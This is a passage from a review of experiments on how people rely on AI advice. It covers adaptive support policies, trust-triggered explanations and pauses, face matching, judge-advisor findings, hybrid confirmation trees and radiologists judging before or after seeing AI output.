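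Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. Daniel, for example, is an obese 31-year-old cook who wants to become more flexible and lose weight. Pilates, tai chi and yoga suit him better than running, dancing and skipping because only they help with flexibility. When the simulated AI was wrong, it gave a true but unhelpful reason. One such reason was that running would make Daniel work as hard as he could.

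For each question, the software could show

- no advice,
- an explanation without a recommendation,
- both together, as in AI-first, or
- a button that revealed both on demand.

It based this choice on five facts: the person's need for cognition, their score on three questions at the start, the concept involved (such as safety or exercise intensity), their record so far on that concept, and whether the AI was right. These facts can combine in 64 ways, which the researchers call states.

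To collect data, the researchers gave 142 people a random mixture of the four kinds of support. They then used a method called Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward support a brings in state s. After each recorded answer, the estimate changes by

α × (r + γ × best next estimate − Q(s, a)),

where r is the reward, α sets the size of the step and γ says how much future rewards matter. When the aim was accuracy, the researchers set γ to zero and r to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The formula then just moves each estimate towards the share of right answers that people gave with that support in that state, and the finished policy picks the support with the highest estimate.

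The method had little data for each choice. The 142 people each gave 24 answers with some kind of support, or 3,408 in all, spread over 256 combinations of state and support. That is about 13 answers per combination, so many of the individual choices must have been close to guesses, even if the policy as a whole was good.

The researchers also trained policies to help people learn. They rewarded these policies when a person correctly answered a later question about the same concept without help, and set γ to 0.99 so that future rewards counted almost fully.

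Each policy used all four kinds of support, and none used any single kind in more than 53% of states. When advice was available on demand, people low in need for cognition, meaning those who dislike thinking, seldom asked for it in this task, though a designer might worry that they would click at once and copy the answer. People high in the trait were more than twice as eager to see the advice. For people low in the trait, advice on demand may work much like having no AI, which protects them from its mistakes but also deprives them of its good advice.

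Buçinca and colleagues then tested the policies on 316 new people and again on 964. In both experiments, people supported by the accuracy policy were significantly more accurate than those given any of the alternatives, which included a recommendation with an explanation every time, explanations alone and support chosen at random. People with a high need for cognition and people with a low one both benefited, and some groups achieved complementarity.

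Learning was harder to improve. Only people low in need for cognition learned significantly more under the learning policy than under the accuracy policy, and only in the smaller experiment. The effect did not reappear with three times as many people, so it may have been chance. The researchers think the main problem is a shortage of good options, because they know of only one kind of support that has helped people learn in an experiment, which is giving an explanation without a recommendation.

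The accuracy gain held outside the group that supplied the training data, in a sample large enough to take seriously. However, it has not been tested on another task, and the policy again took as input whether the AI was right, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. This also makes the comparison with ordinary AI-first unfair, since the policy could hide the AI's mistakes and ordinary AI-first had to show them. A better test would compare the policy with a simple rule that hides wrong advice from everybody. If the rule did equally well, the questionnaires and skill scores would be adding nothing. The paper's summary of its experiments does not include this comparison.

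Harvard SEAS announced that the method improved performance "more than any other type of AI support that's used today", which goes further than this evidence. The experiments tested only four kinds of support, and judgment-first was not one of them.

A policy learned from other people's records may also suit a particular person badly. Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, built Modiste, a tool that learns a separate policy for each person as they work. It must try different kinds of support to see which helps, so some of a person's decisions serve as experiments. In their tests, Modiste was useful when people benefited from different kinds of support for different tasks.

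### Making people pause when they trust the AI too much

Modiste assumes that a person's response to each kind of support stays the same. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, object that every success or failure people see changes their trust, and therefore how they treat the next recommendation. The same doctor might need slowing down after the AI has been right five times in a row and encouragement to listen after it has made a bad mistake.

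Members of the public answered school science questions with two options, and doctors chose among four diagnoses for simulated patients. Everyone made their own judgment first on each of 30 problems. After each problem, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The simulated AI was right about 71% of the time, or 64% in a version that exaggerated its confidence.

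Doctors' trust in the AI predicted both how often they accepted its wrong diagnoses and how often they rejected its correct ones. They accepted 26% of the wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of the correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% at other times. These figures cover only cases in which the doctor's first answer differed from the AI's.

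Srinivasan and Thomason first tried changing the explanation. When trust was below 5, the AI gave reasons for its recommendation. When trust was above 8, it gave reasons why the recommendation might be wrong. Each group had 30 members of the public or 20 doctors. Reasons in favour improved accuracy by 10–19% when trust was low, and reasons against improved it by 8–20% when trust was high. Showing either explanation all the time worked less well, and always giving reasons in favour made the doctors less accurate overall.

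Part of the benefit at low trust could have come from an enforced wait. People who saw reasons in favour could not give a final answer for 15 seconds, which was meant to make them read the text. A further experiment on the science questions tested delays without explanations, with 30 people in each group:

| Person's trust | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | A message said that the AI was thinking, and the advice appeared after 10 seconds | No clear benefit |
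| Above 8 | The advice appeared at once, but people had to consider it for 10 seconds before giving a final answer | Less overreliance and higher accuracy |

The message, which was untrue, did not persuade distrustful people to accept more good advice. This suggests that the explanations had helped them through their content, not just the delay.

The pause at high trust is more interesting for designing enforced waits. The software had already made these people wait 10 seconds before committing to their own answer, yet a further pause still helped once they could see that the AI disagreed. Slowing down therefore seems to help even after people have judged for themselves, at least when they trust the AI so much that they might otherwise drop their own answer at once.

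The experiment does not show that the pause should depend on trust, because no group had to pause every time. A constant pause might have worked equally well, though with more waiting, or people might have learned to ignore it. The case for adapting the pause relies on an analogy with the explanations, which the researchers did test in a constant version.

The results also come from small and somewhat unstable groups. Srinivasan and Thomason pooled decisions from all participants, so a person whose trust was nearly always high counted many times in the high-trust figures. Averaging by person gave similar trends, but most groups had fewer than ten people with enough decisions at low or high trust. An intervention can also change who is in those groups, because people who avoid a mistake may report different trust afterwards, so a difference between groups at high trust may partly reflect different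 people or different moments.

Srinivasan and Thomason took their trust thresholds from a first study and applied them to new participants. The explanations helped both members of the public and doctors. They also helped on the science questions when a real language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, replaced the simulated AI. When trust was low or high, accuracy rose from 58.4% to 67.8%. Overreliance at high trust fell from 56.4% to 42.4%, and underreliance at low trust fell from 65.1% to 44.4%. The pauses have not been tested as widely.

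A working system would also need to estimate how much its user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from the record of a session, such as the AI's accuracy on the last five problems. The best estimate correlated at only 0.51 with the trust users reported, and every method was poor at identifying the moments of low or high trust when the system should step in.

Asking people directly how much they trust the AI is more promising, since participants were about as accurate whether or not they had to rate their trust (61.9% against 60.2%). But they learned after every problem whether the AI had been right, whereas a doctor or a loan officer may not find out for months, if ever. Srinivasan and Thomason think people without immediate feedback may adjust their trust based on how sure they are of their own answers, so someone who is confidently wrong could lose trust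 in an AI that is right.

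## Face matching and the correct advice that people refuse

People who are sure of a wrong answer tend to refuse correct advice, and a more accurate AI gives them more correct advice to refuse. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested three ways of holding back an AI's advice. The AI was right 92.5% of the time, much more often than the simulated AIs in the meal and alien experiments. They preregistered all three experiments.

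Participants, recruited online in Germany, decided whether two photographs of faces showed the same man, as a border officer does with a passport. Half of the pairs matched. The advice, "match" or "mismatch", came from FaceNet, a real face recognition model. Participants knew that the advice could be wrong but not how often. The best 10% earned a bonus.

### How much refusal a design can afford

Let a again be the AI's accuracy, o overreliance and u underreliance. In a task with two options, replacing one design with another gives

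change in accuracy = (1 − a) × (fall in o) − a × (rise in u).

A design that lowers overreliance and raises underreliance therefore improves accuracy only if

(fall in o) / (rise in u) > a / (1 − a).

The right-hand side is the number of correct recommendations for each wrong one.

| AI's accuracy | The fall in overreliance must exceed the rise in underreliance by a factor of | Rise in underreliance that cancels a 10-point fall in overreliance |
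|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 6.7 points |
| 75% | 3 | 3.3 points |
| 92.5% | 12.3 | 0.8 points |
| 99% | 99 | 0.1 points |

If a design led people to reject an extra 10% of the wrong recommendations from the AI in the face-matching experiments, but also an extra 1% of the correct ones, it would do more harm than good.

The rule treats all errors as equally bad, which they seldom are. Kokje and colleagues suggest that more scepticism towards the AI suits high-risk work such as passport control, although underreliance is the bigger worry when an AI far outperforms people. But an officer can admit an impostor by rejecting a correct "mismatch" as well as by accepting a wrong "match". If the AI made both kinds of error at the same rate, it would correctly flag about 12 impostors for each one it missed, however rare impostors were. An officer worried about impostors should therefore be more sceptical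 when the AI reports a match, but not when it reports a mismatch.

### Advice and similarity scores on request

In the first experiment, 80 people each judged 160 pairs of faces. For half of the pairs, the AI's advice appeared with the faces. For the other half, people had to press a key to see it, which they did 26.5% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly. When the AI was right, people were slightly more accurate if its advice was always visible (p = 0.049). When it was wrong, they did somewhat better with advice on demand, but that difference was not significant, and each person saw only 12 wrong predictions.

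People followed advice more when they had asked for it. On pairs where the AI was right, the odds of a correct answer were 1.5 times as high after a request as when the advice appeared automatically. On pairs where the AI was wrong, average accuracy was lowest after a request. Kokje and colleagues think people asked when they were undecided and then took whatever answer they got. On pairs where they didn't ask, they avoided the AI's mistakes but also missed its help, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

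In the second experiment, 77 people saw the AI's verdict on every pair. This time the optional extra was the AI's similarity score, a percentage for how alike the two faces were. Scores above 60% counted as a match. People asked for the score on 12% of the pairs where the AI was right and 20% of those where it was wrong, so they had some sense of when to doubt the AI. But after asking, they followed the verdict less often and were less accurate than when the score was always visible, mainly because they rejected correct advice.

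People seem to ask for the verdict when they are undecided and for the score when they have doubts. The score did little to settle those doubts. A similarity of 62% shows that the AI nearly chose the other answer, but it doesn't indicate where to look. Overall accuracy again did not differ significantly between showing the score on request and always showing it.

### Advice that appears only when it disagrees

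In the third experiment, each of 86 people judged 40 pairs without AI, 40 with AI-first and 40 with conditional advice.

| Share of all decisions | AI-first | Conditional advice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong although the AI was right | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Wrong after seeing the AI's wrong advice | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Wrong with the AI, so no advice appeared | – | 1.9% |
| Right | 92.3% | 93.2% |

Both designs were significantly better than no AI, and they did not differ significantly from each other. With conditional advice, people were 0.7 points more accurate than the AI alone, which is too small a difference to be firm evidence of complementarity.

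Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. Their figures suggest that conditional advice did the reverse. The AI was wrong on 7.5% of pairs. People ended up accepting its wrong answer on 2.1% of all pairs under AI-first and 2.8% under conditional advice, or 28% and 38% of the AI's errors. Underreliance fell from 6.0% to 4.3% of the AI's correct predictions. By the break-even formula, accuracy rose by about 0.9 points (0.925 × 1.7 − 0.075 × 9.3).

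The disagreement is over what to count as overreliance. Kokje and colleagues count it only when the advice was on the screen, which leaves out people who made the same mistake as the AI without seeing its answer. The AI didn't cause those mistakes, but some people who accepted wrong advice under AI-first would have made the same mistake alone, so a fair comparison has to include both groups or neither.

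People's first answers were right 88% of the time. The AI contradicted them on 15% of pairs, about 530, and was right in 338 of these disputes. People switched to the AI's answer 59% of the time when it was right and 16% of the time when it was wrong. They could therefore tell good advice from bad quite well, but they still refused 138 correct recommendations and accepted only 31 wrong ones.

Kokje and colleagues also report that people agreed less often with correct advice when it appeared only after their own answer had contradicted the AI's. This comparison covers only the advice people saw, which under AI-first includes all the easy pairs on which they would have agreed with the AI anyway. When the cases where no advice appeared because the person already agreed with the AI are included, people agreed with the AI more often under conditional advice than under AI-first.

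Each time the AI's advice contradicted their answer, people rated their confidence in their final answer from 1 to 7. They were more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they made a mistake. But when they switched to correct advice, they were no more confident than when they made a mistake. The researchers didn't ask about confidence under AI-first, so this low confidence after switching may not be specific to conditional advice.

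### Why people hold on to their own answer

Psychologists studied this reluctance long before AI advice became common. In a typical judge-advisor experiment, a "judge" estimates a quantity, such as the distance between two cities, then sees an adviser's estimate and gives a final answer. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) found that people tend to give their own opinion more weight than the adviser's, which *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) calls egocentric discounting. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) reports that the average weight of advice is commonly between 0.2 and 0.3, meaning that people move, on average, only 20% to 30% of the way from their first estimate to the adviser's.

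How much people lose by giving advice too little weight depends on how accurate the adviser is. Suppose the person's estimate and the adviser's are equally accurate, with independent errors and no tendency to be too high or too low. Weighting them equally halves the person's expected squared error. Giving the advice a weight of only 0.25 still cuts it by 37.5%, since 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. But if the adviser's expected squared error is a quarter of the person's, the best weight on the advice is 0.8, which cuts the person's error by 80%, while a weight of 0.25 cuts it by only 42%. People who give a very accurate AI the same low weight they give a colleague can therefore miss much of the possible improvement.

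In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) argue that people discount advice because they have more evidence for their own opinion. People know the reasons for their own estimate and how strong those reasons are, but they see only the adviser's number.

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel tested whether people would do better without an opinion of their own. They asked students to estimate the calories in various foods from other people's estimates. Some students saw the name of each food. Others were "blindfolded", meaning they saw only a letter in place of the name and had only the advice to go on.

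| | Average error, food named | Average error, blindfolded | Confidence, food named | Confidence, blindfolded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (67 students) | 76 calories | 66 | 56% | 47% |
| Study 2 (89 students) | 76 | 66 | 56% | 48% |
| Study 3 (92 students) | 78 | 64 | 58% | 44% |

The students who knew less were more accurate and less confident. In the first study, those who knew the food recorded an estimate, saw five others and kept their original figure 52.5% of the time. Their final answers were about as accurate as the average of two estimates picked at random, although they had six they could use. Averaging all six would have reduced the error to 55 calories, less than either group's error.

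In the third study, the blindfolded students learned the name of the food after giving an estimate. They then changed about 80% of their estimates and became much more confident (60%), but no more accurate.

People may discount advice even when they haven't recorded an answer of their own. Students in the second study never wrote down a first estimate, yet those who knew the food did as badly as in the first study, presumably because they formed a private opinion anyway. If so, showing the advice first won't always stop people from clinging to their own view. But this compares two separate experiments, and Himmelstein's *Measuring Persuasion Without Measuring a Prior Belief* cites recent studies in which merely asking for a first answer changed how people used advice.

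The calorie studies also don't show that people should suspend judgment when an AI advises them. The blindfolded students had five or six independent opinions whose errors partly cancelled out. Someone with one AI recommendation and no view of the case can only copy the recommendation, including any mistakes.

Even the order in which people see advice and make their own judgment does not reliably have the expected effect. In five studies, Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, found that people who saw advice first ended up close to it less often than people who judged first. Their explanation, as summarised by Joaquin (2023) in *The Debiasing Effects of Algorithmic Advice*, is that people who see a number first ask themselves whether the truth is higher or lower, then move away from it. This "push-away" effect was more likely when people lacked confidence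 in the advice. Over a wide range of advice, the two orders gave similar accuracy.

Joaquin's own experiment, on investment estimates, had the opposite result. Algorithmic advice improved people's estimates only if they saw it before making their own. Those who judged first stayed close to their initial estimates and did not do significantly better than people who had no advice. Because the advice was accurate, the experiment could show the disadvantage of judging first but not the protection it gives against wrong advice.

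### Judging first on questions people find hard

People hold on to their own answers much less when they know they are guessing. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people two difficult logic questions each from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to count by eye. Everyone answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers made the advice on the logic questions right half the time.

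One group saw ordinary advice. A second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it, and a third saw it with the model's less certain words highlighted. The fourth got an "implicit answer", which argued for one of the five options without naming it, or gave the calculation for a jar without its final step.

| Logic questions on which the first answer and the advice differed | Adopted wrong advice | Refused correct advice |
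|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 56% | 34% |
| Reminder to verify | 44% | 29% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| Implicit answer | 37% | 42% |

All four groups answered before seeing the advice, so the 56% in the first row shows that answering first gives little protection against wrong advice on a hard question. Only 36% of first answers were right, so many people must have been glad of an alternative. In the face-matching experiment, where 88% of first answers were right, people gave in to wrong advice 16% of the time.

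Highlighting and implicit answers significantly reduced the adoption of wrong advice. They also seem to have increased refusals of correct advice, though that rise could be due to chance. Only the plain reminder significantly improved the balance between good and bad reliance (p = 0.04). This is weak evidence for putting a warning under every answer, because Bo and colleagues made many such comparisons without correcting for their number, and the reminder did not significantly improve the balance in the jar task. The researchers also expect people to stop noticing a warning that never changes.

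No version significantly changed accuracy. Across all groups, accuracy on the logic questions rose from 36% to 46% after the advice. Copying the advice every time would have given about 50%, and choosing correctly whenever either the person or the advice was right would have given 62%. With five options, rejecting wrong advice is worth less than the break-even rule assumes, because the person may still pick another wrong answer.

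The changes had other drawbacks. People spent longest on implicit answers. In the jar task, they took nearly twice as long over these as over ordinary advice, relative to their first answer. They rated ordinary advice highest, and rated highlighted advice significantly lower for accuracy, helpfulness and the confidence it gave them. On the logic questions, people's confidence rose more after they chose wrongly between their own answer and the AI's than after they chose correctly, so asking people how sure they are would be a poor way to find these mistakes.

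### Good first answers that wrong advice undid

People who judge a case before seeing the AI's advice can reach a good answer and then abandon it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements in three criminal cases and rate the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI also rated each case. Its rating was correct in the first two cases and contradicted the statements in the third.

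One group first confirmed or changed the AI's rating, then gave a judgment without the rating on the screen. The other group did these steps in reverse order.

| Right answers in the case where the AI was wrong | AI's rating first | Judgment first |
|---|---|---|
| Personal judgment, AI's rating not on screen | 37% | 66% |
| Confirming or changing the AI's rating | 34% | 43% |

The large gap between 37% and 66% shows that bad advice does damage, because it compares people who had already seen the wrong rating with people who hadn't. The second row shows whether judging first repairs that damage, and the difference there was not significant. The judgment-first group lost 23 points after seeing the AI's wrong rating.

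Few of them adopted the AI's answer outright. There were three possible ratings, so anyone who was neither right nor in agreement with the AI must have chosen "medium". In the judgment-first group, 32 of the 74 people chose "medium", while only 10 agreed with the AI. Wrong advice mostly made people hedge, so a measure of overreliance that counted only full agreement would have missed most of the harm. A task with two options, such as face matching, doesn't allow hedging.

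A second experiment, with 260 people, used nine cases with clearer statements. The AI rated three of the cases wrongly, and personal judgments of those three were again better when people made them before seeing its rating. For example, when the statements pointed to innocence, people put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 if they judged first and 28 if they had already seen the AI's rating. Once the AI's rating was on the screen, 31% of the judgment-first group and 30% of the other group got all three cases right. Roughly a fifth to a quarter of each group accepted at least one of the AI's errors.

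People may comply more readily at work than in the laboratory. Agudo and colleagues modelled their screens on RisCanvi, a system that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia, and cite a report that officials there disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. Officials work under pressures that the volunteers did not face, and they may also see cases with less one-sided evidence.

Agudo and colleagues suggest that people should judge first and that someone else should examine any disagreement with the AI. Their data support having people judge first, because the initial judgments were worth keeping, but the researchers did not test having someone else examine the disagreements.

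### Combining the answers without showing the advice

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) examined a procedure they call a hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen either answer, decides. Nobody has to judge whether to trust the AI, and at least one person has independently chosen the final answer.

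If people are right with probability h, the AI with probability a, and all their errors are independent, the accuracy of the procedure is

h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h.

The first term covers cases in which the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases in which only one of them is right and the second person sides with that one. If people are right 70% of the time (h) and the AI is right 80% of the time (a), the result is 82.6%, better than either alone.

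Berger and colleagues tested the procedure on ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions on skin cancer, colonoscopy, fake videos, news headlines, online reviews and rearrests. They paired people who had judged the same case without AI and worked out what each pair would have decided. The procedure beat ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and 4.45 points overall (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27).

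| When the AI contradicted the first person | Person who received the advice | Independent second person |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: chose its answer | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: rejected its answer | 80% | 47% |

The procedure raised accuracy by getting people to accept more of the AI's advice, including more of its mistakes. People who received advice were good at rejecting wrong advice, mainly because they tended to reject the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time, so by the break-even rule it was worth accepting a few more errors in order to reject much less correct advice. A researcher who measured only overreliance would have judged the procedure to be worse, even though it improved accuracy.

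The 47% also shows that the errors were not independent. When the AI was wrong, the second person was also wrong about half the time, presumably because some cases mislead both people and machines. With the measured rates, the procedure's accuracy in the example above falls from 82.6% to about 80%. That is no better than copying the AI, but still about four points better than giving the AI's advice to one person.

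The extra accuracy requires more labour. The share of cases that a second person had to decide ranged from 22% for book reviews to 49% for spotting fake hotel reviews. Some of the gain may come from this additional person, since the comparison was with one person who had advice. Berger and colleagues did not test the obvious alternative of giving one person advice and sending only the remaining disagreements to a colleague. Nor did anyone use the procedure in real work, where people might take less care if they knew that a colleague would settle disputes.

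The result also depends on who breaks the tie. Pairing someone with a second person of average or high ability worked better than giving them AI advice, but pairing them with a poor performer worked worse. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the most experienced staff for disputed cases. In the hotel review task, where people without help were right 51% of the time, close to chance, the procedure did worse than explained advice in three of the versions tested. Across all 16 comparisons with explained advice, however, it was more accurate in 11.

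Other ways of combining answers need only one person. In a 2018 study cited by Kokje and colleagues, Phillips and colleagues merged the similarity ratings of one trained face examiner and one algorithm, and the combination made no errors. Such methods need both the person and the AI to add useful information. In their tests of people alongside GPT-5-mini, Xu and colleagues found that the small gains from combining answers came mainly from datasets where the AI's lead was modest and people were reasonably accurate. People outperformed the AI on only one dataset, a test of spotting deception, and by less than two points.

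## Clinicians who judge before seeing the AI's answer

Radiology had judgment-first software years before the experiments on meals and faces. Computer-aided detection (CAD) programs mark possible abnormalities on a medical image, such as a nodule on a lung scan. When CAD is used as a "second reader", a radiologist reads the image unaided, then sees the marks and looks again. When it is used "concurrently", the marks are available throughout, much as in AI-first designs.

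The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, first issued guidance on testing these programs with clinicians in 2012. The current version, FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), lists the timing of the marks among the factors that may affect clinicians' performance, and gives an example test for each order.

| | Second reader | Concurrent |
|---|---|---|
| When the marks appear | Straight after an unaided reading | At any time during the reading |
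| How to test them | One session can include both readings of a case | Clinicians read each case with and without marks in separate sessions |

The guidance recommends at least four weeks between sessions, so that clinicians don't remember the cases. The guidance is not binding, but US rules require makers of some programs, including those that look for breast cancer on mammograms, to show that clinicians perform better when they use the program as instructed. In a companion document, *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022), the FDA asks makers to describe when clinicians should use the program during their work. It asks makers to report the effect on reading time only if they make specific claims about it.

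Both tests compare reading with marks to reading without them, so a program can pass without anyone finding out whether the other order would have worked better. The second-reader test also gives clinicians a second look at every image, and some might have spotted a missed nodule on that look without any marks. The FDA suggests a stricter comparison for second-reader programs, in which two clinicians read each case.

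There seems to be little evidence on whether radiologists keep to the second-reader order in everyday work. In a test, the software can hold back the marks until the radiologist has recorded an answer, so the results show what the order can achieve when it is enforced. A radiologist in a clinic with a long list of scans might instead glance at the image, switch on the marks and start from there, which would turn second reading into concurrent reading.

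### Detection, false alarms and reading time

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) reviewed seven studies in which radiologists looked for lung nodules on CT scans with and without help from software. Some of the programs were older CAD and some were modern AI.

| | Second reader | Concurrent |
|---|---|---|
| Studies of detection | 5 | 3 |
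| Nodules found without help | 21–73% | 64–72% |
| Nodules found with help | 38–86% | 80–84% |
| Average change in reading time per scan | +78 seconds | −11 seconds |
| 95% confidence interval for that change | −58 to +213 seconds | −499 to +476 seconds |

With both orders combined, radiologists found about 39% more nodules with AI help (95% interval 8% to 79%). False alarms also increased with help in four of the five studies that counted them, but most of the five gave too little information for Singh and colleagues to calculate an average.

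The two columns come largely from different studies, with different scans and readers, so they can't show which order is better. The changes in reading time were not significant. For concurrent reading, the true average could be anything from eight minutes faster to eight minutes slower, a range too wide for a hospital to use in planning its staffing. If second reading does add 78 seconds, a radiologist who reads 40 scans a day would need another 52 minutes.

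A few older studies directly compared judging first with concurrent reading, in which clinicians see the AI's output as they read the scan. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, says this evidence is limited and its results vary, but several studies found concurrent reading faster and only minimally less accurate. In the alien puzzles, judging first under time pressure similarly took longer and improved accuracy only slightly, if at all.

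Showing the marks from the start does not always lead to more false alarms. *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians' Performance* (2021) reviewed studies of concurrent reading of chest images. Eight reported both sensitivity (the share of abnormal cases doctors caught) and specificity (the share of normal cases they correctly cleared). Sensitivity rose in all eight, while specificity rose in five and fell in three.

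Recent studies of newer AI have mostly compared it with no AI, so they don't show whether it matters if clinicians judge before or after seeing the AI's answer. Their results also differ on whether AI saves time. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), AI cut the average time to read a brain scan from 179 to 136 seconds. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* (2025), AI raised one radiologist's median reading time from 107 to 122 seconds and the other's from 89 to 103.

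One reason may be that an AI mark can lead a radiologist either to stop searching an image or to search it further. The European guide cites mammography data in which AI shortened reading time for normal cases and slightly lengthened it for abnormal ones. A trial could settle much of this by randomly assigning radiologists to judge real patients' images before or after seeing a current AI's answer, but nobody seems to have published one.

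### Veterinary radiologists and 33 possible findings

The closest thing to such a trial is an experiment by Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*. They recruited 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, with a median of nine years' experience. Each radiologist looked at X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's answer before making a judgment, and eight made their own judgment first.

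The AI, which Mars was considering for use at work, gave its confidence that each finding was present and flagged the finding with a red triangle if that confidence was at least 60%. Fogliato and colleagues counted a finding as present if at least half of the 10 to 13 radiologists who had read the image had marked it. They deliberately chose many images on which those radiologists had disagreed.

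| | AI-first | Judgment-first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings marked as present | 71% | 65% |
| Unflagged findings marked as present | 7% | 8% |
| Accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Images on which the AI seemed useful | 36% | 17% |

The differences in the first two rows (p = 0.04 and p = 0.07) were significant only by the fairly lenient standard Fogliato and colleagues used, which was one-sided tests with a threshold of 0.1. The difference in accuracy was not significant.

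The first row understates the effect because most findings were absent and everyone agreed about most of them. Someone who marked nothing would have matched the AI on 89% of findings and been right on 93%, a higher accuracy than either group achieved. The flagged findings better indicate how much the AI influenced people.

The 60% threshold allows a neater test because the AI rates findings at 59% and 60% as almost equally likely to be present, but only the one at 60% gets a red triangle.

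| AI's confidence | Marked as present, AI-first | Marked as present, judgment-first |
|---|---|---|
| 55–59% (no flag) | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65% (flag) | 48% | 40% |
| Difference | 28 points | 15 points |

The judgment-first group gave nearly all its final answers before seeing any flags, so its 15-point difference probably comes from the findings themselves. The extra 13 points in the AI-first group are then a rough estimate of how much the triangle swayed people. A statistical model of the whole range of confidence also gave a clearly significant 13-point gap.

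This influence helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. On the findings that radiologists usually agree about, where the "true" answer is most reliable, the AI-first group was right 96% of the time when the AI was right and 62% when the AI was wrong, compared with 94% and 66% for the judgment-first group. Judging first therefore reduced overreliance by 4 percentage points and increased underreliance by 2.

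This AI was right 94% of the time over all findings. At that rate, accuracy improves only if overreliance falls by nearly 16 times as much as underreliance rises. Here it fell by only twice as much, which implies that accuracy dropped by about 1.6 points. The groups were too small to establish this, since the standard errors of these percentages were between one and four points.

Timing made less difference for the most serious findings. When the AI flagged a condition that needed immediate care, the AI-first group marked it 67% of the time and the judgment-first group 65%. For less serious flagged findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists put more effort into the critical diagnoses, as one would expect from the cost-benefit account of overreliance. But they made this comparison only after seeing the other results, so it needs testing again.

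### Advice that came after the work was done

Judging first is supposed to make people compare their own answer with the AI's. The veterinary radiologists hardly did so, changing 70 of their 10,560 first answers, about 5% of the ones that disagreed with the AI. In the face-matching experiment, people who disagreed with a correct AI switched to its answer 59% of the time.

The AI was probably right in about two-thirds of these disagreements. It differed from the judgment-first group's final answers on 11% of findings and was four percentage points more accurate, so the AI must have been right and the radiologist wrong on about 7.5% of findings, and the reverse on about 3.5%. But "right" here means agreeing with the majority of an earlier panel, on images chosen because that panel was divided, so some radiologists who kept their answers may have had good reasons.

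Fogliato and colleagues expected clinicians who judged each image before seeing the AI's answer to take much longer, but the two groups averaged 189 and 191 seconds per image. Those who judged first often spent very little time on the AI's answers afterward. Clinicians also worked at such different speeds, from about one minute per image to more than six, that the study could have missed a real difference of over a minute.

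The AI-first group seems to have taken the AI's output more seriously even when rejecting it. For each finding, radiologists could say that they would ask a colleague for a second opinion. When they marked a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, the AI-first group did so 22% of the time and the judgment-first group 9%. Seeking a second opinion after disagreeing with the AI is sensible, and judgment-first was supposed to encourage that kind of reflection. However, some radiologists never asked for a second opinion, so a few individuals may have strongly affected these figures.

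Radiologists who judged first also rated the AI lower. On whether it had made them faster, they gave it an average of 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the AI-first group. They also found it useful less often, and the gap between the groups grew from under 10 percentage points on the first five images to about 30 on the last five. This may be because a list of findings is less useful to someone who has already checked all 33 than to someone about to start, rather than because they were prejudiced against the design.

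Fogliato and colleagues think the problem is that a radiologist who has already reached a diagnosis has to stop, reassess it and confirm it again. Psychologists have found that people dislike reversing decisions. On this explanation, judging first lowered overreliance mainly because the radiologists ignored the AI, not because they got better at telling good advice from bad.

The researchers would rather improve AI-first than abandon it. They suggest that radiologists could explain in writing why they disagree with the AI on a critical finding when its confidence is very high. This resembles the Home Office's arrangement, in which only rejecting a recommendation requires an explanation, and it would make accepting a high-confidence error the easiest choice. They also suggest asking a second radiologist to review such disagreements, which avoids that problem if the second radiologist is free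 to side with either the first or the AI.

The experiment also differed from real work. The radiologists had one image per dog and no medical history, whereas they would normally have several views and some notes. They also knew that no animal's treatment depended on their answers, so they may have been less careful than usual.

### Biased advice in mental health emergencies

Cognitive forcing has also failed where the AI's errors were unfair as well as wrong. In the experiment on psychiatric assessments of violence risk mentioned earlier (Shrika Vejandla and colleagues, *Scientific Reports*, 2026), three forcing designs did not reduce bias, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

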